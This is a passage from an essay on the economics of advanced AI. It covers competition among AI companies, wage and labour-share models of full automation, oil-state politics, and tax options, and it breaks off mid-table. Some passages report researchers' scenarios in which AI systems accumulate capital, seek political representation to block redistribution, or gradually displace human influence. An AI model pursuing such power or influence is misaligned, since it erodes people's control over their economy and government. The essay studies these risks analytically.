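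As for network effects, Goldstein and Salib think user data no longer matters much. Since late 2024, companies have improved their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Good practice problems are scarce, but engineers can make them without a billion users. Customers also have different tastes. A programmer may prefer Claude and a mathematician ChatGPT, and some people will pay for both.

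Their description fits the market of 2026 well, particularly the swings in OpenAI's share of business spending, but they underestimate the cost of staying at the front. They compare about $1 billion for training and perhaps $5 billion for running the models with more than $10 billion of revenue. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, and it has to keep spending because each lead is so short. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses mainly to investment in research and growth. That may be right, but a company that wants to lead still needs investors who will put up tens of billions of dollars. Few companies can find them, though many can afford to catch up.

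They illustrate their view with a scenario for 2045 in which AI has raised the world's annual output from $110 trillion to $672 trillion. Four AI companies together account for 6% of economic activity, and each takes in $10 trillion. But competition holds their profit margins to 1%, like those of American grocery stores, so each makes $100 billion in profit. Nearly all the gain goes to other people, and wealth may become more equal.

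At 25 times its yearly profit, such a company would be worth $2.5 trillion in 2045. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year would pay about $410 billion for it today. In October some investors thought Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, so they must expect it to have larger margins, take a larger share of the economy, or earn its money much sooner.

Goldstein and Salib accept that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain, such as a chip manufacturer, could take the gain instead. The effect on equality would then be very different, even though the AI companies would be just as competitive.

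The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a possible path to concentration in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). A factory has to be reasonably close to its customers, but a few companies in Silicon Valley and China can sell AI to the whole world. Governments that fear falling behind relax the rules for these companies, which use this advantage to buy up firms in energy, logistics and other industries. Carvalho treats this as an unlikely extreme. He adds that concentration depends on how easily others can catch up with the best models. Goldstein and Salib's case also depends on this.

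AI that does research could make it harder for trailing companies to catch up. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI develop better AI. He says the company told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development.

Suppose a leader is four months ahead when its AI doubles the speed of its research. If the follower never gets the same help, the leader makes two years of ordinary progress in the next year while the follower makes one, so the lead grows from four months of ordinary progress to sixteen. If the follower builds equally good research AI four months later, it will still be four months behind on the calendar. But the leader makes eight months of ordinary progress in those four months, so the difference in quality between their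 products is larger and the leader can charge more.

A leader can also slow its followers by not releasing its best model, because rivals then can't train their own models on its answers or use it for their research. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, The Next Web reported. Companies may hold models back for safety reasons, but doing so still slows their rivals.

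A company that withholds its model earns nothing from selling access to it, so it has to profit in another way. It could write the $1,000 reports itself and sell them for $950, design drugs, or trade shares. It would then compete with its own customers, and it might keep far more than it could by selling tokens. No company is publicly known to have earned large sums this way. Still, this possibility is the best reason to doubt that today's competition would continue once a company had human-level AI, because the followers Goldstein and Salib describe would have no released model to copy.

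### Have knowledge workers lost income?

If AI companies and their suppliers were already taking over the income from knowledge work, some knowledge workers should be earning less. Sharp and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Studies of the whole economy have found little change, but studies of the most affected industries show companies hiring fewer juniors, while senior employment has held steady or grown.

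The best known of these studies is by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who use records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They sort jobs by how much of the work AI could do, and compare young workers in the most exposed jobs with others, allowing for changes that affect a whole firm. In the first version, from August 2025, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to the rest. In the August 2026 update, it was 19% below that of their peers.

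A relative gap can exaggerate the loss of jobs. If the exposed group and its peers both start with 100 jobs and the peers grow to 110, a gap of 19% puts the exposed group at about 89. It has 21 fewer jobs than its peers but has lost only 11, because employers never created the other 10. Some of the missing workers will also have found jobs in other fields. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors report no widespread displacement. The gap could also have other causes, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. But it has lasted more than a year since the first study, which makes a temporary hiring slump a less likely explanation.

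Employers may want fewer junior staff even though several studies have found that AI helps inexperienced staff most. If a senior analyst can use AI to do the work she used to give two juniors, the firm saves more by not hiring the juniors than by making them better at their jobs. Sharp and colleagues doubt that the benefit to beginners would last if firms moved from AI tools to agents that carry out whole tasks with little supervision.

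When a firm doesn't hire a young graduate, the graduate loses an income, but this confirms step four only if somebody else receives the money. The firm may keep it as profit, spend it on AI, pay its senior staff more or waste it.

Some spending on AI appears to be wasted, or at least slow to produce value. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied programmers who use AI, in work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026. AI raised the programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. A team that once wrote 100 pieces of code for every 10 releases might now write 280 for every 13, and the AI company charges for all 280. Its revenue can therefore grow much faster than the value its customers get, at least until they learn to review and use what the AI produces.

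In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' own estimates, and few firms can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in a year.

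AI may have saved a firm money even if its profits haven't risen. Research firms that pass the whole saving on to pension funds would truthfully tell a survey that AI had not raised their profits.

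## Economic models of full automation: who owns the income?

AI companies are competing for customers while people still do most knowledge work, but the fourth step of the argument is mostly about a later time, when machines can do nearly all of it. No country has ever had such an economy, so economists study it with models, which are equations for what goes into production and how much each contributor earns. A model's conclusions depend on its assumptions, and economists who disagree about full automation mostly start from different ones.

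### When machines set the wage

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, uses one of the simplest models:

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings and lorries, *L* is human work, and *M* is machine work, done by AI compute and robots. Because the model adds *L* and *M*, a unit of machine work is a perfect substitute for a unit of human work, and an employer will use whichever is cheaper. Economists usually call AI that can do all human cognitive work artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Korinek assumes that robots will be able to do physical work soon after AGI arrives.

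In this model a wage can't exceed the cost of the compute that does the same work. The analyst who gets $6,000 for a report on a chain of shops could charge no more than $100 once a machine can write an equally good one for $100. If each report takes her two weeks, she would earn at most $50 a week. Today she could look for a better-paid job, but in the model she competes with machines in every other job too.

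Korinek compares this with earlier economies. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and labor was plentiful, so the population grew until wages barely kept workers alive. Then technology and capital grew much faster than the population, and the shortage of workers raised wages to about twenty times subsistence. AGI would make labor plentiful again, because companies can build machines far more quickly than families can raise children.

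Suppose work earns 60% of output, whoever does it, and machines do nine tenths of the work. People's work then earns 6% of output, the machines' work earns 54%, and the remaining 40% goes to the owners of ordinary capital. Output would have to grow tenfold for that 6% to equal 60% of today's output. If it grew more than that, people's total pay would rise.

### Where the other 54% goes

AI companies would not necessarily get the 54% of output that pays for machine work. Suppose that, of the $54 in every $100, $36 replaces chips that have worn out or gone out of date and $9 pays for electricity. That leaves $9 for whoever invested in the data centres. If anyone can build compute and several companies offer equally good AI, competition will hold that return to what savers could earn elsewhere, and the AI's developer will earn no rent. Nobody can spend the $36 on food or holidays, because it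 takes the form of new chips. Subtracting it from the $100 leaves $64, ignoring wear on other equipment, and people's $6 is about 9% of that.

Rent goes to the owners of whatever is scarce:

| What is scarce | Who gains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Customers, through low prices, while investors earn an ordinary return |
| AI that is good enough to do the work | The developer that has it |
| Chips | Chipmakers, and anyone who already owns chips |
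| Energy, land or minerals | Owners of power stations, land and mines |

When economists predict that the gains from automation will go to capital, they may mean any of these owners. A pension fund with shares in a power company could profit greatly from AI while the developer of the model only breaks even. Workers could lose nearly all of their share of income without any AI company making an unusual profit.

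The scarce factor may also change over time. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that compute may earn very high returns at first, then the same return as other capital once investors have built enough of it. They add that reaching that point could take a long time.

A shortage of chips also protects wages, because a machine's report then costs more and the analyst can charge more for hers. She loses most of that income when chips become plentiful.

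### When wages rise and the labour share falls

Perfect substitution is an extreme case. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily firms replace workers with capital when the relative price changes. In Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment relative to labour, which makes σ equal to 2. The division of income then depends on how much capital there is per worker:

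*capital income* / *labour income* = *c* × (*K* / *L*)^((σ − 1) / σ)

where *c* is a constant. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, and capital's share shrinks as capital accumulates. A bakery with one baker gains little from a second oven and nothing from a fifth, so ovens become cheap to rent and bakers become expensive. If σ is above 1, firms keep finding uses for extra capital, and its share grows.

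The table starts from an economy in which labour gets 60% of income and capital 40%. It shows what happens when capital per worker doubles and technology stays the same.

| σ | Output | Wage | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +25% | +56% | 75% |
| 2 | +36% | +17% | 51% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | +40% | No change | 43% |

When σ is 2, wages rise while the labour share falls, so a falling labour share does not prove that workers are getting poorer. Extra capital does not lower the wage in any of the three cases. But wages can fall when technology lets machines do tasks that only people could do before, unless higher productivity creates enough demand for the remaining tasks.

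Most estimates put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, well below 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. The review found strong support, at least for the United States, for the view that capital is not a close substitute for labour.

If that is right, the accumulation of machines should have raised the American labour share, but that share has fallen since the 1970s. Automation is one possible explanation, because moving tasks from people to machines can lower the labour share even when σ is low. Companies with few competitors may also have kept more of their revenue as profit.

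*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models AI as a separate kind of capital. In the model, AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI exceeds a threshold, which Yango places well above standard estimates. But those estimates come from an economy in which machines needed people to run them, so while they are a reasonable guide to the next few years, they are a poor guide to the effects of human-level AI.

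### A race between automation and investment

To study the path to full automation, Korinek and Suh divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Walking over uneven ground, for example, takes much more computation than adding up a spreadsheet. As computers steadily improve, machines take on harder tasks. The long-run result depends on whether there is a hardest task. If the human brain's abilities are limited, machines will eventually be able to do everything it does. If tasks can be ever more complex, some will always be left for people.

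| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period | Rise forever, at about the pace of the past century |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse sooner |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then recover and grow with output |

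In the AGI scenarios, wages collapse even while output grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual.

Wages can also collapse before machines can do every task. Suppose a country has 100 workers and 300 machines, each machine does as much as one worker, and producing anything takes an equal amount of every task. If machines can do half of the tasks, the 100 workers must do the other half, and employers compete for them. If machines can do 80% of the tasks, the remaining 20% takes only 80 workers. The other 20 have to compete with machines, and since any of them could replace one of the 80, everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns for its owner. If investors then build another 300 machines, the remaining tasks need 140 workers, and workers are scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

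They also find that slower automation could benefit workers considerably, but the economy would lose a growing amount of output. If AI also speeds up research, the returns to all factors can rise, including wages. But if minerals or other fixed resources hold back growth, the economy can stagnate and wages can still collapse. Where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars may earn more and more while most people's work loses its value.

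*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the American economy only up to 2030. It assumes that AI affects only cognitive work and that robotics does not progress rapidly. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, but other wages are 34% higher because workers such as electricians and builders are still scarce.

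If the labour share would otherwise have stayed at 60%, workers' total income in this scenario is about 1% lower than without AI, and capital owners' income is about 80% higher. Cognitive workers also lose income relative to manual workers. Korinek and colleagues assign no probability to the scenario. In their modest scenario, AI adds only 1.6% to output by 2030.

Owners gain so much in the extreme scenario partly because 2030 is so close. In standard models, investors eventually build enough machines to bring the return down to its usual level. The remaining gains go to workers, because nobody can manufacture more workers. But building the machines takes time, so owners get part of the gain in the meantime. Full automation removes workers' long-run advantage, because a company that needs more labor can buy machines instead.

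### Paid for the compute you save

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more optimistic result about wages, although the labour share still falls to zero. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do any work given enough compute, and that compute grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and literature. In his model, continued economic growth requires more bottleneck work but not more supplementary work.

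Machines eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes a sum:

*output* = *A* × (*machine compute* + *human compute*)

Human compute is the amount of compute it would take to do people's work, and *A* is now the value of a unit of compute. Each person earns the value of the compute she saves. Her wage stays above zero because that compute could be doing something else, but it stops growing with the economy. The labour share is human compute divided by the total compute of people and machines. It is 10% when machines have nine times as much compute as people, and 0.1% when they have 999 times as much.

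Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. On those figures, the world's computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Even a hundred times more computing power would match at most 10 million brains, in a world of about 8 billion people. AI may need far less computation than a brain, and the estimates are rough. But if they are anywhere near right, compute would be scarce when AGI arrived, and chip owners would earn large rents until more chips were built.

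The scarcity of compute also affects how wages change during the transition to full automation. If a shortage of compute limits automation, machines take over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other ones. If compute is plentiful and automation has to wait for better algorithms, a company can automate a task as soon as somebody works out how, and the workers who did that task can suddenly lose income. Workers whose tasks can't yet be automated may earn a large premium until machines can do those too.

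Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. People could always set up a zone without AGI and work as they used to, so employers outside would have to pay them at least as much in total as they could produce in the zone. He concedes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce land or energy.

A serious weakness of Restrepo's model is that people start with only their own labour, whereas real workers use machines, buildings and electricity that others own. Suppose each person in the zone produces $60,000 a year and pays $15,000 for land, power and tools. If demand from data centres raises those prices fivefold, the inputs cost $75,000, more than the person produces. Restrepo answers that wages and the income from land would still rise together, and that people own the land as well as their labour, but workers who rent their homes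 don't receive their landlords' gains.

### Can the labour share fall to zero?

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when extra capital raised wages and lowered returns. Once robots and AI can do all work, they argue, extra capital will no longer have these effects, and his argument will hold. Capital's share of income, which has ranged from 20% to 40% in rich countries, would then rise towards 100%.

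The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If all income came from capital, and every kind of capital earned the same rate of return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. The highest national Gini coefficient on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

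Some kinds of capital would gain much more than others. About half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help make chips or robots. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all. Trammell and Patel expect the largest gains to go to young companies built around AI, which small investors can rarely buy into. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Owners of natural resources get about 5% of the world's income. Trammell and Patel see little sign that this share is rising, although they expect natural resources to become a bottleneck eventually.

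To contain this inequality, Trammell and Patel want a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated across the world. If one country taxes more than another, investors can put their new profits in the country with the lower tax. An investor takes about a decade to have twice as much capital there at a return of 5% a year, but only one year at a return of 100%.

Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income a great deal, but says a rise to 70% is very different from a rise to 100%. He sees two ways for the labour share to reach zero. Machines could be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital could grow without limit while workers still earned something. He thinks perfect substitution would make labour worthless, but in Restrepo's model a perfectly replaceable worker still earns the cost of the compute that would replace her. The labour share then reaches zero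 only if compute keeps growing, so unlimited growth matters in both of Albrecht's cases.

Investors will keep adding machines forever only if the return always exceeds depreciation plus what they require for postponing spending. Suppose a $100,000 robot brings in $30,000 a year and investors want 5%. If the robot loses 20% of its value each year, it has to earn $25,000, so they build more. If rapid progress makes it lose 33% a year, it has to earn $38,000, so they stop. Fast progress makes new machines better substitutes for people, but it also makes existing machines obsolete sooner. In that case, a tax on capital could hurt workers by discouraging the investment that raises their wages.

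Albrecht's objection works against a labour share of exactly zero, but a small share is enough to support most of the fourth step. The same progress that makes old robots obsolete also makes new ones cheaper or better, so investors may well keep building for a long time. If people have only 6% of output when investment stops, a share above zero will be little comfort to them.

### Would today's owners keep their share?

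In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks whether the people who own the machines at the start would still own them much later. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world. This is surprising under the paper's simple starting model, in which whoever controls resources also controls what those resources produce, so a patient owner who reinvests everything should keep the same share of the world forever.

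He thinks the model fails mainly because people are the most important resource and nobody controls the next generation, since children don't reliably share their parents' values. Someone with 1% of the world's capital gets only about 0.3% of the world's income, because most income is wages. Governments tax fortunes and redistribute them. Owners also die, and the managers who take over have their own aims.

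Machine intelligence could reverse each of these. The owner of a machine could decide what it and its successors value. Someone with 1% of the capital would own about 1% of the machine workers and collect 1% of the income that used to be wages. Copies of a trusted machine manager could run the owner's fortune indefinitely. Machines might also gain political representation and use it to prevent redistribution. Shares of any size would then last, and people who owned nothing would still own nothing. Christiano considered this plausible but far from certain, and warned that much of the influence could pass to machines with alien values during the transition.

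His point about politics is the weakest. If governments never let machines vote, people can still vote to tax the machines' owners, at least while they keep enough influence for their votes to affect policy.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that owning capital now would secure a share of the future economy. His example is the aristocracy, which owned most of the land and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Factories and railways needed huge investment, which seemed to favor the aristocrats, but within one or two centuries they had become minor figures in most industrial countries, often without a revolution. Their wealth was in farmland, and industrialists who had started with much less earned far higher returns.

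Buying a small part of everything is only a partial defence. Millidge points out that much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from companies that don't exist when it begins, and some of them need little outside money. An aristocrat could not buy shares in a cotton mill that its founder had financed with a small loan. An index fund today has a similar problem because it can't buy every start-up.

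Small losses then add up. If newcomers capture a fraction *q* of the economy in each round of growth, the share left to the original owners after *n* rounds is

*share* = (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* at 1%, the original owners lose half of their share in 69 rounds. At 50%, they have less than 1% of it left after seven rounds. They may still be much richer than before, since the economy has grown. Millidge suspects that newcomers have historically taken more than half of the value. He expects many future newcomers to be AI systems that build up their own capital. He also expects whoever manages a company to have more control over it than distant shareholders do. If the law doesn't let AI systems own property, the gains will go to the people who own the successful systems.

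Christiano had partly anticipated this. He argued that if some of the gains go to lucky newcomers, a rich owner can also own machines that look for the same lucky opportunities. That works only if the owner can invest in every promising venture, which Millidge denies. They may be describing different periods. While new kinds of company keep appearing, fortunes can change hands as they did in the nineteenth century. Once technology settles down and machines have replaced the founders, the leaders have much less reason to expect challengers. If so, an AI company's early lead in 2026 is valuable but far from secure.

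People who expect shares to become permanent have a reason to save more before that happens. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models this race. When AI takes over human work, each household receives a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth at that moment:

*household's share* ∝ (*its wealth* / *average wealth*)^λ

The parameter λ sets how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount. If λ is 1, a household with twice as much wealth as another gets twice as much AI labour, and if λ is 2, it gets four times as much. With λ at 1, one-year interest rates before AI arrives rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without competition for AI labour. Households can either consume a dollar or use it to increase their share of AI labour, so they lend it only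 at a high interest rate.

The households face a prisoner's dilemma. Each saves more to get ahead of the others, but since they all do it, none gets ahead and all consume less. Maresca assumes that the amount of AI labour is fixed and that everyone shares the same forecasts of when AI will arrive. Both assumptions probably exaggerate the effect. Companies could build more compute after AI arrives, and he admits that many households may expect life to go on as before. Households that live from one pay cheque to the next can't save more, whatever they expect.

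### Income that machines might not take

People may keep paying for some work because a person does it. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for humans, such as those of priests and judges, "nostalgic jobs". With enough of these jobs, wages could keep rising even when machines could do everything. Suppose people always spend a fifth of their income on services reserved for humans. In a $100 trillion economy, 3 billion workers would share $20 trillion, or about $6,700 each. If machines made the economy ten times as large, each worker would get about $67,000.

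Restrepo doubts that many services are safe from automation. He imagines an AI therapist that is available at any hour, never gets tired and knows its patient perfectly, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. If enough compute can make up for the lack of a human, the cost of that compute caps the human therapist's wage. People may keep some of this work only because so many want to do it that their pay is too low to justify using a machine.

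The disagreement depends on what customers want. A therapist's patient may only want to feel better, in which case a good enough machine can compete for her money. A couple who want their friend to officiate at their wedding won't accept a machine, however much compute it uses. Most knowledge work is at least as exposed to competition from machines as therapy is. A pension fund that buys an analyst's report on a chain of shops wants to know whether the chain can repay its debts, and has no particular wish for a human author.

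Bottlenecks offer less permanent protection. If machines can do everything except check a shop's stockroom in person, the analyst may earn a great deal for those visits, because every report depends on them. She keeps that income only until a robot can make the visit. A legal requirement that a human sign each report would protect her for longer. But if signing takes ten minutes and needs little skill, other displaced analysts will offer to do it for less.

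## Oil states: how rulers treat people whose work they do not need

The fourth step of the argument is that when a machine takes over the analyst's job, she loses influence as well as her fee, because nobody needs to bargain with her any more. Economic models of automation can't test this because they don't include ministers, voters or police. The closest real parallel is oil-exporting countries, where a small workforce can produce most of the national income and the government can pay its bills without needing much from everyone else.

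Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on rents from a resource, usually paid by foreigners, instead of on taxes from its own people. A government that depends on taxes needs people to earn well, report what they earn and put up with paying. In return, they can demand roads, courts and a say in how it spends the money. A government that lives on oil doesn't need their taxes, and it can use the oil money to buy off generals, tribal leaders or anyone else who might cause trouble.

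Whether a government relies on taxing its people also affects what it spends on them. Spending $100,000 to educate a child is a good investment for the government if she will later pay $300,000 in tax. If she will never pay tax, a ruler who builds her a school must have some other reason.

### Four oil exporters

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites earlier reports that oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Norway has the second-highest score on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy, and its citizens can vote their government out. Saudis pay no income tax on their wages, and the state employs many of them, but the king appoints the government and the country has no elected national parliament.

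Comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea is a better test of what rulers choose to do, because for years both had autocratic rulers and similar resource income per person. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog made this comparison in work that Drago and Laine quote at length.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 | Just over $8,000 |
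| Ruler in that period | Sultan Qaboos | President Teodoro Obiang |
| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

Oman's public services grew quickly, and its child mortality fell faster than almost anywhere else in the world. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the oil money, and most people remained extremely poor. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman's figures make that very hard to believe.

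Eibl and Hertog think rulers want above all to stay in power, and after that to keep as much of the money as they can. They therefore expect most oil-rich autocrats to enrich a small group and neglect everyone else. The exceptions are rulers who face a credible threat of revolt and use welfare to calm it. When Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, left-wing rebels were fighting the government in the south. He had little need of ordinary Omanis' taxes, but he gave them clinics and schools, largely because he had reason to fear them.

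### Does oil hinder democracy?

Two pairs of countries are too few to show whether oil changes how a country is governed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money kept taxes low and spending high, which reduced the pressure for democracy. They also spent more on internal security. And oil brought in wealth without moving people into the factory and office jobs in which workers elsewhere had organised and demanded rights.

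Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in much more than oil, and it was an absolute monarchy before anyone drilled there. They therefore assembled data going back to 1800 and followed each country over time. A simple version of this approach is

*democracy* = *country effect* + *year effect* + β × *oil reliance* + *error*

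The country effect absorbs everything about a country that stays the same, such as its geography, so β measures only what happens when that country comes to rely more on oil. If a kingdom scores 2 out of 10 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, and a republic without oil scores 9, comparing the two suggests that oil lowers the score by seven points, while the kingdom's own history suggests that oil has no effect. Haber and Menaldo found no tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. In many of their tests, resources seemed to help democracy slightly.

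Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect on democracy depends on who gets the money. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. A data set that begins in 1800 has far more years before that change than after it. When Andersen and Ross let the effect differ between the two periods, they found that oil had hindered democracy in the later one.

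Their reply is persuasive, because a ruler can't buy loyalty with money that goes to shareholders abroad. But a government can discourage democracy without abolishing it, and most of the countries in question were autocracies to begin with. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Oil probably helps autocrats stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies.

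### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine apply the theory to AI, arguing that governments and large companies look after people who bring in money or could threaten their power. If AI earned the money, governments would have less reason to pay for schools, and companies would have no reason to offer good salaries. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, which is the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and stay poorer than others.

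Drago and Laine question whether anyone would still fund schools, even if parents wanted human teachers. People often cite teaching as a job that will survive because parents may always want a human in the classroom. Drago and Laine also expect competition between countries to discourage generosity, because a government that taxes its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that lets its companies reinvest the money.

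They think AI could be worse than oil in two ways. First, AI doesn't run out. Oil does, so exporters eventually have to develop other industries, and Saudi Arabia has eased some restrictions on women while trying to do this. Second, an oil state still needs people to guard the palace and run the ministries, whereas AI and robots might do that work too. A government that could detect a revolt early and stop it with drones would have little need to copy Oman. This is the most worrying part of their case, because fear of revolt protected people whose work rulers didn't need.

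One proposed warning sign is a rise in the share of public revenue that comes from companies. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By this measure, the resource curse would be taking hold if AI companies came to provide as large a share as oil does in Norway or Saudi Arabia, or as mining does in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where it provides about a third. But Norway already relies this heavily on oil without suffering the curse, so the share of revenue alone is a poor guide to how a government will treat its people.

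*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a wider process that doesn't require a ruler with bad intentions. The paper argues that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because states can't function without them. Citizens pay taxes. They also staff the army and police, so a government can't be sure that soldiers will obey an order to fire on a crowd. As officials and judges, they interpret the law and can soften an unjust rule or decline to apply it.

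AI could replace people in all of these roles, and each replacement might look sensible at the time. Automated offices would process claims faster, and a country that kept human soldiers might fear a neighbour that had replaced its own. Elections could continue while ministers relied on AI to decide which laws to pass and how to write them. Citizens would then find the law harder to understand and challenge. Kulveit and colleagues consider outright tyranny possible, but also describe a milder outcome in which people live comfortably but have hardly any influence.

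They also see a danger in redistribution, the usual remedy. A worker who pays $15,000 a year in tax can deprive the government of that money by striking or emigrating. If she instead receives $15,000 a year from the government, it can threaten to stop paying. Redistribution would protect her from poverty, but she would lose her leverage over the government and become dependent on it. Brynjolfsson's "The Turing Trap" describes the same problem, but with people depending on the owners of the machines instead of the government.

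*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like this for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose control. The assumption matters because data centres need permits, electricity and a fairly orderly country. If millions of people lost their incomes and responded with strikes, sabotage or votes for a ban, they might stop AI's advance while they still had the power to do so.

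### How much of the state do wages pay for?

The United States is still far from resembling Saudi Arabia, because about three quarters of its federal tax revenue comes from labour (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026, *The future of tax policy*). Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of the revenue, and income tax on wages and pensions brings in another 39%. Individual income taxes bring in about 49% in total, but roughly a fifth of that comes from business and investment income.

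If a country taxes income from work at 40% and income from capital at 20%, and work earns $60 of every $100 of output, the government collects $24 from workers and $8 from owners. Workers then pay three quarters of its revenue. If people's work earns only $6 of every $100, as in the earlier example in which machines do nine tenths of all work, the government collects $2.40 from workers and $18.80 from owners. Its revenue falls from 32% of output to about 21%, and workers pay only about a ninth of it.

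A government in that position might still be rich. If output had grown tenfold, it would collect more than six times as much as before. Like the government of an oil exporter, it would have plenty of income but get little of it from people's work.

Smaller amounts of automation could strain public budgets much sooner. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model the European Union, where governments generally tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for health care and education. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, but the budget deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of output if public services grow in line with demand. Nearly all of the increase in the deficit comes from income shifting towards capital.

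If governments freeze the amount of services they provide, the deficit falls by 1.5 points instead. In the main scenario, services could grow by 7.3% without adding to budget pressure, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. AI would therefore leave room for more nurses and teachers, but not as many as a richer public would want, unless taxes rose.

Foreign ownership makes the problem worse. Bastani and colleagues find that if foreigners supply the extra capital, pressure on the budget rises even when services are frozen, because the owners spend their profits abroad and may pay tax there too. Most countries would be in the position of an oil importer rather than an oil state, because they have no leading AI company and would lose taxes on wages without gaining much from taxes on AI.

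### What to tax instead

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists several taxes on AI that politicians and executives in the United States have proposed. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search engine DuckDuckGo, suggested adding 10% to what customers pay for tokens and saving the money for displaced workers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic floated a 3% levy on revenue from the use of models. At their pace in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would together pay about $3 billion a year under that levy, compared with federal revenue of roughly $5 trillion. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, objects that a token tax would mostly push customers towards foreign models.

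Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask which taxes would raise money with the least damage. Their answer changes as people become less important to the economy:

| | Taxes on work | Taxes on consumption | Taxes on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main source | Supporting | Supporting |
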